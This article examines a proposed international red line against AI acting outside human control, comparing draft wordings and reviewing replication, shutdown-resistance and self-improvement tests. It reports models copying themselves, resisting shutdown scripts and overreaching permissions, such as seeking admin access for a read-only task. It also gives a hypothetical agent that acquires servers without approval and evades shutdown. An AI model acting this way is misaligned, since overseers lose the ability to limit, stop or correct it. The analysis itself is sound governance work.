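# A Red Line on AI Acting Independently of Human Control: Definition, Verification and International Proposals

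## What is a red line for AI, and when does an AI act independently of humans?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition, agreed in advance, on a use or behaviour that the parties regard as unacceptable in any circumstances. Scientists, campaigners and UN officials have proposed several, including a ban on AI systems that act outside human control, for example by copying or improving themselves without approval, or by resisting shutdown. The idea reached a wide audience in September 2025, when civil-society groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed this appeal to governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

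Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the concept of a red line to humanitarian law and arms control, particularly the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Those bans rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, however well anyone manages them. Global Partners Digital (2026), which approaches AI from human rights law, similarly reserves red lines for cases where no safeguard is sufficient and holds that better design or oversight can deal with the rest.

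### Prohibitions and thresholds

A threshold is a measurable point at which a duty or a prohibition begins to apply. In AI policy, the duty is usually to add safeguards. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert meeting, describes thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A threshold can be based on a model's abilities, the estimated risk of harm, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The classic example of a threshold for estimated risk is in aviation, where US regulators accept a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI has too short a record of accidents for anyone to set such a figure with much confidence.

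When a system passes a threshold, its developer can continue after adding protections, but no added protections would allow it to continue past a red line. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies made a conditional promise, agreeing to name levels of severe risk that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The *Global Call* cites OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous hacking abilities as a red line already in operation, but that rule requires the company to halt development only until it has specified good enough safeguards. This makes it a strict threshold, rather than an unconditional prohibition like the landmine ban.

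Even campaigners use the term "red line" loosely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses it to mean a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments. One interviewee, a former researcher at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This description fits a flat ban fairly well, because a ban that doesn't weigh cases on their merits gives developers no way to argue for an exception.

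A prohibition still needs a measurable boundary. The OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post rather than a statement of OECD policy, suggests identifying definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable conduct, then narrowing the grey area case by case.

### Limits on people and limits on systems

Some red lines forbid people to use AI in certain ways, such as running mass surveillance or delegating the launch of nuclear weapons. Others forbid the AI system itself to take certain actions, whoever asks for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, uses cameras to illustrate the difference. European law restricts what people may do with AI video surveillance. A limit on the AI's own behaviour would mean that an AI agent never spies through a webcam,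 even when spying would help it with a legitimate request.

Limits on use and limits on behaviour are enforced differently. A state can police how people use AI much as it polices other human conduct, by penalising violations afterwards. Penalties do not deter software, so a limit on behaviour has to work largely as a design requirement. The developer must show before release that the system will stay within the limit, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the reactor is safe. Russell and his co-authors want such limits to be clear enough to measure, to cover only conduct that is obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. Self-replication and breaking into computer systems come first on their list of examples, though they do not advocate making any item on it law.

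A ban on AI acting outside human control mainly limits how AI systems behave. It must also cover what people do with them, because someone may release a system from control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises this possibility. In both cases the duties fall on people, because a treaty can bind states, and through them developers and operators, but cannot bind a program.

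### Three meanings of acting independently

Much confusion comes from the word "independently", which covers three different situations. Suppose a firm puts an AI agent, an AI system with tools for taking actions such as running code, in charge of its rented cloud servers. On Monday traffic surges, and the agent rents forty extra machines within the monthly budget. On Wednesday the budget runs out, and the agent opens an account with a second provider without approval. On Friday the firm finds out and gives the shutdown command, but the agent keeps running because it has put a working copy of itself on the new machines.

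Monday's conduct is authorised autonomy, meaning that the agent works without step-by-step approval, within limits that a responsible person has set and can change. This is ordinary commercial practice in 2026. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed the default in its programming agent for most individual and team subscribers. A person previously had to approve each step, but an automated check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The practice extends well beyond programming. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the accountancy firm EY and Oxford Economics, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*.

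Firms have reservations, too. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported that among organisations deploying autonomous agents, 56% of respondents in August allowed certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and such a large drop in one month suggests that the survey is noisy as well as that firms are having second thoughts. In a survey of 1,100 technology professionals described in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026), most organisations still limited their agents' autonomy. But a firm that sets limits and then leaves the agent to work within them has still authorised autonomy.

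Requiring a click at every step would not restore much control either. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. In a trial that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine requests. 13.6% refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the comparison with the automated check deserves some caution, but the evidence of fatigue is harder to dismiss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes, for anyone auditing such a system, that where approval is a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than the firm's policy states.

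Engineers describe these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop", and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, defines the terms. With a human in the loop, the machine prepares an action but carries it out only after explicit approval, so an engineer would confirm each of the forty servers. With a human on the loop, the machine acts alone within a pre-authorised range of reversible actions, while a person can veto or halt it in real time and checks a sample afterwards. With the human out of the loop, people learn of the actions later or never, as when the firm learns of the servers from its bill.

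In practice, humans are moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to be supervising differently rather than neglecting to supervise. Even a human who is out of the loop may still have control, since an unwatched system may stop as soon as it is told to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a five-step scale on which the user's role shrinks from operator to observer, and even the top step includes an emergency off switch.

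A general ban on authorised autonomy would therefore outlaw a large trade to protect a safeguard that often fails. Campaigners want to forbid even well-supervised delegation in a few settings, above all nuclear launch, but those are limits on how people use AI. A slower danger, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, is that people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control, even though no system has disobeyed anyone. This may prove serious, but it involves no single act that a red line could forbid.

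An AI agent can exceed its authority even when its owner can still close the account it is using. For example, when an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. Whether a red line should prohibit such overreach depends on how serious it is, because minor cases are common. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US Senate bill whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. That definition covers the billing episode and many ordinary software faults, unless the bill's closing words about harm to humanity apply to every item in the definition.

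A red line based on resources has another problem: it could prohibit gains that humans have permitted. The OECD post on red lines tentatively defines "power-seeking" as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that some participants at a closed-door meeting in London in December 2025 favoured barring advanced models from large financial or cloud-computing services. Either rule could prohibit the agent from gaining the forty machines on Monday, even though it had permission. It also gained computing power on Wednesday, but without permission.

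By Friday the owner can no longer stop the agent, but definitions differ on whether this counts as loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the system must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The firm has therefore lost control under the EU wording once it can no longer count on the shutdown command, but not under the stricter definition as long as the second provider can simply switch the machines off.

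Stix and colleagues divide this range into three grades. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the standard case is human extinction. Friday's agent starts near the bottom of this scale and moves up with every copy that nobody can find. A prohibition that covered only strict loss of control would come too late to enforce, so a useful one has to cover less severe events from which people could still recover.

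Sometimes an agent cannot be stopped because its owner has not built a way to stop it. In the EY survey, only 65% of leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) put the share of enterprises unable to stop runaway agent spending in real time at 21%. Neither figure implies that any software resisted. A rule against unstoppable systems would cover agents that lack shutdown controls as well as agents that resist shutdown. That is probably a merit, since outsiders face the same running program either way.

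Wednesday and Friday, then, are the serious candidates for prohibition, and the term "independent action" fits both. It does not fit Monday.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a system is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. A system may be able to do everything the agent did on Friday and never do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both as necessary for loss of control, along with opportunity, which depends on where people deploy the system and what access and permissions they give it. In the server example, capability is whether the agent can get through the second provider's sign-up checks and install a working copy of itself. Propensity is how many times out of a hundred it opens an account when its budget runs out and it could have asked instead. Opportunity is whether it has a payment card and an open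 internet connection.

Opportunity is the easiest of these for an owner to change. The firm could have prevented what happened on Friday by withholding the card on Monday. Stix and colleagues recommend starting with opportunity because, they argue, researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability as how well it performs on tests. Autonomy can therefore change without a matching change in capability. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so users seem to have been letting the models work more independently with abilities they already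 had.

A prohibition has to target one of these. A rule against a capability lets a regulator act before any harm occurs, but it also catches models that have never misbehaved. A rule against the conduct itself spares those models but may apply only once the copy is out. The *Global Call* blurs the distinction by describing AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the wider debate leans towards capability rules, under which developers would have to demonstrate, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous ability. Such rules are an awkward fit for independent action, because the skills behind Friday's escape (renting servers, installing software and managing accounts) are the same ones the firm was paying for on Monday.

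### Why proponents want an international rule

A copy of an AI system can run on any rented computer. If those machines are in another country, the developer's own government cannot order them shut off, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that shutting down servers would no longer work at all against a system that can replicate reliably. Harm also crosses borders; the OECD post on red lines gives financial crises and pandemics as examples. Developers could also respond to a strict national law by moving to a laxer jurisdiction, which gives each government a reason to keep its own rules weak. The *Global Call* proposes a treaty to stop this race to the bottom. To keep developers from relocating, a treaty needs to include the states where a company could plausibly build a frontier model, which for now are few, but dealing with copies requires a way to get a server switched off in any country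 that has a data centre.

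## How has the line been worded, and would the wordings work in a treaty?

Experts, campaigners and US legislators produced five main wordings of the red line on AI acting independently of human control between 2018 and 2026, and none of them is law. The wordings differ on four points that a treaty would have to settle: whom the rule binds; whether a breach means having an ability, using it or building a system that has it; what counts as human approval; and what evidence would prove a breach.

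### The termination principle

The oldest version comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI (2018), which hundreds of experts and dozens of civil-society organisations support. The *Global Call* summarises the guidelines' termination principle as a duty to switch a system off once "meaningful human control can no longer be ensured".

The principle applies only once control of a system fails. The people responsible for the system must then stop running it, even if they had permission to run it. The principle does not restrict what developers build or forbid authorised autonomy. To prove a breach, an investigator would need to show that the system stayed on and that the operator could no longer ensure control at the time. The first can be shown from server logs, but the second is much harder to prove because "ensured" can be read strictly or leniently.

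On the strict reading, an operator who cannot guarantee control must already shut the system down. Hardly any frontier model could stay on by that standard. In discussions that The Future Society reported in 2026, experts pointed to a basic gap in the scientific understanding of powerful AI systems, which might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. On the lenient reading, the duty begins when the system has stopped obeying. That is at about the time the operator can no longer fulfil the duty, because the system ignores the shutdown command. The principle is most useful in the period between, when the operator is losing control but can still shut the system down, but it includes no test for when that period starts.

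### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, leading scientists, including Chinese and American researchers, agreed on five red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a system must not have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The same rule applies to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Later proposals draw on this wording.

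Under the other four red lines, no system should take actions that unduly increase its power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The line on deception helps testers check compliance with the others, because test results are weak evidence if a system can fool its testers.

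Most of this wording concerns ability, so a system that can copy itself crosses the line on replication even if it never does so. The line on power-seeking concerns actions instead, and the word "unduly" means someone has to judge how much power a system may properly acquire. An agent that rents forty extra servers within its budget would presumably not cross it.

The word "assistance" makes the rule on replication stricter than it looks, because a system must be unable to copy itself unless a person both approves and helps. A cloud service that launches extra copies of itself under a general permission breaks the rule, since it has approval but no help. Requiring help is useful to inspectors because a person who enters a key or starts a machine leaves a trace, and an engineer can design a system so that copying fails without that step. Approval is easier to fake or to give carelessly, and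 the statement does not specify whether one approval covers a single copy or all future copies.

The rule is worded as a limit on AI systems, but the enforcement plan in the IDAIS statement places duties on governments and developers. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, national regulators would adopt common requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of a country's rules. Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for example by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer would therefore have to prove that its model cannot copy itself, and an inspector would not have to catch it doing so. However, a failed attempt in a test may mean only that the model did not use its full ability.

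The wording also covers a new system only if its abilities are similar to or greater than those of the system that made it. A frontier model would therefore not cross the line by building a much weaker program that spreads by itself.

### The Global Call's examples

The campaign behind the *Global Call* offers examples of what states might prohibit, without endorsing any particular one. It leaves the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The campaign has updated its text since the 2025 launch, and the wording discussed here is from mid-2026.

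One example would bar anyone from developing or deploying AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits this rule to Chinese and American scientists but has changed their wording. The prohibition now applies to the people who develop and deploy systems, and they break it as soon as they build a system with either capability. It no longer covers small improvements, although it doesn't say how to measure what counts as significant. The new wording also drops the requirement for human assistance, which helps cloud services that expand automatically. It omits the scientists' sentence about new AI systems, so a developer could argue that a successor trained from scratch is a different system and that nothing has improved itself.

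Elsewhere on the same page, the campaign says the Beijing statement restricts systems that replicate or evolve "without human oversight". This is a looser standard than authorisation, which must be given before a system acts, because a person can oversee a system just by reviewing what it has already done. The difference hardly matters in a campaign document, but in treaty negotiations a government whose companies only monitor their systems would insist on "oversight".

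How authorisation relates to capability is also unclear. A model that has the necessary skills and an open cloud account can copy itself even without authorisation. Permission makes a technical difference only if something enforces it, such as an account that requires a person to enter a code before a new machine starts. So the example could require developers to remove the skills from the model, or only to lock the accounts. Removing the skills would severely limit a coding agent, which needs them for ordinary work. Locking the accounts is normal security practice, but it does not help if a thief steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them elsewhere.

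The campaign's other relevant example would ban the development of AI systems that nobody can shut down immediately "if meaningful human control over them is lost". It comes from the Universal Guidelines, but the campaign's version imposes the duty when a system is designed instead of when a crisis occurs. A developer would break the rule by building a system without a working off switch, and an inspector could ask for a demonstration of it in advance.

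One of the likelier ways to lose control of a system is for a copy to end up running somewhere else, where a switch in the owner's data centre cannot reach it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so nobody can terminate every copy. Read literally, the example would outlaw all open-weight models, however weak, because it sets no capability threshold. Z.ai, a Chinese company known for such models, has signed the appeal. It presumably reads the example more narrowly, or is reassured by the campaign's refusal to endorse any particular wording.

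The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill from July 2026, takes a more modest approach to shutdown. Politico (2026) reported that it would require companies to create the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down or slow a model. Throttling is a useful addition because abruptly stopping a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid can do damage. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from such technology, which makes it easy to tell who must comply but exempts a small company with a dangerous model. As with the campaign's example, a company's switch would not work against escaped copies.

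### The Athens Roundtable's loss-of-control domain

The London meeting of December 2025, part of the Athens Roundtable conference series on AI and the rule of law, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society says the resulting red lines had notable support but not full consensus. Its summary of unacceptable loss-of-control risks covers AI systems that recursively self-improve, autonomously update their weights, or scheme to get around human oversight.

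Participants discussed three more specific bans. One would prohibit a model from updating its own weights in real time and from "online learning", which means continuing to learn from new data while in use. Another would keep advanced models away from the hardware that hosts them and from large financial and cloud services. Some participants also supported forbidding models to exchange hidden coded messages with each other or with unauthorised people.

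The ban on updating weights is the easiest wording to test in any of the five texts. An inspector can take a digital fingerprint of the weights file and check a week later whether the file has changed, without judging what the model can do or why. But products such as spam filters have long updated their weights through online learning, so the ban covers too much unless it applies only to frontier models. It also misses an AI agent that becomes more capable without any change to its weights, by writing itself better tools or keeping notes on what worked, and one that writes the code that trains its successor.

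The three red lines that participants discussed would not ban self-replication or resistance to shutdown, though participants listed both among the unacceptable risks. The red lines would only make it harder for a system to obtain the servers it needs, so a model that copied itself to a hacked laptop would arguably not breach any of them. Participants also conceded that a capable model might get around limits on access by exploiting backdoors or persuading people to obtain resources for it.

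None of the bans has an explicit exception for human approval, which the participants had reasons to distrust. When discussing military AI, they noted that it is hard to verify whether a person is reviewing a system's decisions or merely rubber-stamping them. They also expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight is enough.

### The US bill's "precursor" traits

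The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the only bill among the five texts. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders's worry that a system smarter than human beings "could act independently of human control". The bill would ban such systems permanently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which preceded the bill's text, extended the definition to any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. A developer would then have to consider how others could modify its model.

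The ban on "precursor" characteristics matters more for existing systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the bill, describes these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. An earlier announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

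The bill is unusually clear about whom it binds. It bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the traits, inside or outside a company, so it covers investors and anyone who has downloaded a model. The ban applies even if the system's owner approves. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor would presumably have to show that the system had the trait and that the defendant knowingly ran the risk.

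The traits are much less clear, and some of them describe ordinary software. A poker program deceives humans, and an agent that edits its own settings file modifies its own functions. A court might well exclude such cases, but companies facing prison terms would be reluctant to rely on that. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes from this that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems. The article is hostile to the bill, but this inference rests on the sponsors' own description. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of most AI software, but it does little to reassure the companies with the most capable models.

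The bill would also have the US government pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence, so its wording could be used in treaty negotiations. It would be harder to apply in a treaty, because American courts could work out over the years what "greatly accelerate" means, but states have no common court for such questions unless they create one.

### Five test cases

The table applies each text, read literally, to five cases. The worm is an ordinary malicious program that spreads by exploiting security flaws. The self-copying service is an AI customer-service system that launches more copies of itself when the queue grows, with permission its owner gave once. The coding agent writes much of the code for its successor, and a manager approves every change without reading it. The dormant replicator is a model that could set up working copies of itself but never has. The fifth case is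 a model with an off switch that stops every copy in its owner's data centre but none elsewhere.

| Case | Termination principle (2018) | Beijing statement (2024) | Campaign's examples (2026 wording) | Athens domain (2026) | US bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | No breach: not an AI system | No breach: not an AI system | No breach: not an AI system | No breach: not an AI system | No breach: not an AI system |
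| Self-copying service | No breach while the owner can stop it | Breach: nobody assists | No breach if a general permission is "explicit" and a lock enforces it | Breach if an advanced model uses large cloud services | No breach on the reported traits, which do not include copying |
| Coding agent, approval unread | No breach | Unclear: people approve and perhaps assist, but do not read | Unclear: a successor may not be the same system | No breach of the ban on weight updates, but "recursively self-improve" may cover it | Breach, whoever approves |
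| Dormant replicator | No breach | Breach | Breach | No breach | No breach for copying alone, though related skills may count |
| Off switch works only at home | No breach until control fails, and then nobody can comply | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach unless the model subverts shutdown |

None of the texts covers ordinary computer worms, although nobody can recall a worm once it has spread. A definition of AI broad enough to include worms would also include much other software, so it makes sense to leave worms to existing laws against hacking. But a program does not have to be very capable to spread beyond anyone's control, as worms do. A rule that applied only to frontier models would miss small AI models that spread in the same way.

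The service that copies itself under standing permission should be legal, since its owner knows how many copies exist and can stop them all. The Beijing statement prohibits it because no person assists with each copy, and the Athens limits on access might also prohibit it because it uses the cloud. A better test would be whether the owner can find and stop every copy, which would allow the service but prohibit an agent that had copied itself to an unknown machine.

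For the coding agent, the results range from no breach to a possible crime, and much depends on whether a manager's click counts as approval. Approval without reading is a realistic worry, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's trial approved a plainly dangerous command. Negotiators who want approval to be informed as well as explicit would have to specify what the approver must examine. Compliance would still be difficult to check, because a log can record who clicked and how long the file was open, but not whether anyone understood it.

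The rules on capability deliberately cover models that can replicate but have not done so, so that regulators can act before a copy escapes. But these rules cover more models as the technology advances. Once ordinary frontier models can replicate, the rules would ban all of them, and governments would probably ignore the rules rather than close the industry. A treaty could instead require strict safeguards for any model that can replicate, and draw the red line at actual replication or at running such a model without the safeguards.

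Only the *Global Call* covers a model whose off switch works only on its developer's own computers, and the same wording covers every other model whose weights could leak. No developer can build a switch that works on someone else's computer against that person's wishes. But developers can make a leak less likely, so a workable rule would require secure storage of the weights and an up-to-date record of running copies, as well as a switch.

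### Why "improvement" is the hardest term

Inspectors can count copies and ask who started each one, but AI-driven improvement is harder to measure and has become part of ordinary business. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason reports that the use of AI in research and development accounted for most of the acceleration.

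There is no obvious place to draw a line on AI self-improvement. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in the program that trains its successor, which few people would call self-improvement. It then makes the training 5% faster, suggests an experiment that turns out well, and designs a training method that the staff adopt. Eventually it plans and runs the whole project while people only fund it. The successor benefits at every stage. The Athens participants noted that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any limit will look arbitrary and provoke dispute.

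The existing wordings treat this work in incompatible ways. The Beijing statement might permit an AI system to do nearly everything, because supplying the chips and starting the training run could count as human assistance. The US bill appears to forbid what the laboratories already do. The word "significantly" in the campaign's example could support either reading. The Athens ban on real-time weight updates does not cover the usual arrangement, in which agents help build a separate model over several months.

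Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and hopes it might win some Republican support. Such a bill would have to define that term because, according to Reason, the existing bill uses it only once and never defines it.

The available measurements don't help much. Companies could report the share of their code that AI writes, but the figure would count trivial lines along with important ones. The speed of progress is closer to what people fear, but it describes a whole company over many months, and estimates of how much AI contributed are open to challenge. Regulating particular events would be more practical. These could include the start of a large training run, a change to the weights of a model in use, or a decision to put a new model in charge of research. Each has a date and leaves records, so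 a treaty could require a named person to approve it. This would not limit what happens between those events, and the named person might approve them carelessly.

### What a testable definition would need

Any wording can first be checked against the three requirements in the World Economic Forum article: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Russell and his co-authors add that compliance should require serious engineering, much more than filtering a model's output.

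Unauthorised replication comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. Improvement fails the requirement of clarity, and it isn't obviously unacceptable, since companies pursue it openly and customers pay for the results. In either case, an exemption for military systems would undermine universality. This article is careful, but it is inconsistent about whether permission matters. It first refers to "unauthorized self-replication", but one of its examples is a flat rule that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The self-copying service might break that rule even with its owner's full consent.

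To handle the five cases sensibly, a definition would need to specify:

- who answers for each system, including anyone who holds a copy of the weights and including government laboratories;
- which systems the rule covers, with a lower limit that leaves out ordinary software but not small models that can spread;
- what counts as a copy or a successor, so that nobody can escape the rule by changing a few numbers in a file;
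- what conduct it forbids, in terms that a log or a running machine can prove, such as starting a copy on a computer that the owner has not listed;
- who may approve an exception, how many copies the approval covers, when it expires, and what the approver must have examined;
- how quickly the off switch must work and which copies it must reach, with room for a gradual stop where an abrupt one would be dangerous;
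- who has to prove what, and which safeguards apply to a model that has the ability but has not used it.

A rule like this would let the customer-service system expand and would cover an escaped copy from its first day. But it would leave out much of what worries its supporters. A system could gain great influence over the people who run it, or speed up AI research until nobody could follow the work, without starting a copy of itself on an unlisted computer.

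Other precise rules have the same weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits training compute, which developers can calculate in advance. But better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, as the Athens participants pointed out, so a fixed limit gradually becomes a less accurate measure of danger. The US bill's vaguer phrase, "could lead to", covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but two governments could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it was legal.

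The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals in general, except for permitted purposes, and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor, so the ban covers a new poison before anyone has listed it. A treaty on AI could similarly prohibit independent action in general and attach a list of specific breaches that inspectors can test for. Experts would have to revise that list far more often than the chemical one, and states would need to agree in advance whether a revision binds a government that voted against it.

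## Can tests show that an AI system is over the line?

A treaty can list specific breaches only if somebody can test for them. No single test measures whether an AI system can act outside human control, so evaluators break the question into parts. They test whether a system can obtain money and computing power, get a model's weights, start a working copy on another machine and keep that copy running. Other tests cover whether it can improve AI models and whether it lets people shut it down. Most of these tests measure what a system can do, but shutdown tests mainly measure what it tends to do.

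### Replication tests

RepliBench, the best-known replication test, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine it runs on. Some tasks require the model to buy computing time from a cloud provider or pass a financial service's identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of these groups, and by summer 2025 two frontier models were above 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

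A model with a 60% average could still fail to replicate in most attempts, because one failed step is enough to stop it. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, and one try at each, it would complete the sequence about 13% of the time. A real agent could improve its chances by retrying, but having to go unnoticed would reduce them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concluded that combining the necessary skills over a long period was beyond current systems.

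Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The share of attempts that produced a working copy rose from 6% to 81% across three releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026, and from 0% to 33% across three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The conditions were easy, since the researchers told the models to replicate and gave them poorly protected machines as targets. They also left out attempts in which a model refused, which made up more than half of the newest OpenAI model's attempts. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model instead of themselves because they have no access to their own weights.

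Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied themselves in full in 13% to 33% of attempts, and some of the copies made further copies. The Beijing statement forbids AI systems from being able to copy themselves unless people both approve and assist, so these three models are arguably already over that line.

Whether a model would copy itself unasked is a separate question, and AISI found no evidence of models trying to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to addressing this question. An agent has to balance the load on a computing service while an automated process keeps scaling the service down to reclaim resources, and the evaluators check whether the agent has replicated itself. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models attempted replication under operational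 pressure.

These results are hard to interpret because an agent whose job is to keep a service running may have a good reason to start more copies. They are evidence of independent action only if the agent also broke a limit, such as a resource quota or an instruction not to spread.

The wider research is limited. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on whether they measured the right thing, covered all of it and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the only two studies of it had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, before the steep rise that Air and colleagues measured. None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its findings would hold in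 the real world, and Air and colleagues' study has the same weakness because its targets were easy.

### Shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the researchers told each model that its next request for a question would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted in some situations, but according to the paper, most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper separates the modest claim that some current systems sometimes resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when the result would be an existential catastrophe, and examines whether the experiments support the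 stronger claim.

It is also unclear why the models resisted shutdown. A model with a list of questions to finish may treat a shutdown script as an obstacle to finishing them, without any tendency to preserve itself. The reason hardly matters for a rule about conduct, since the system kept running after it should have stopped, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the same model would do in a power station.

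A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the off switch instead of the model. If the switch cuts power or network access from outside, and the model cannot reach it, an inspector can operate the switch and see whether everything stops. Whether the model would resist shutdown then matters much less, at least for copies in the owner's data centre.

### Self-improvement tests

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. The human method trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. However, its method made training much slower,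 and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at similar running times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

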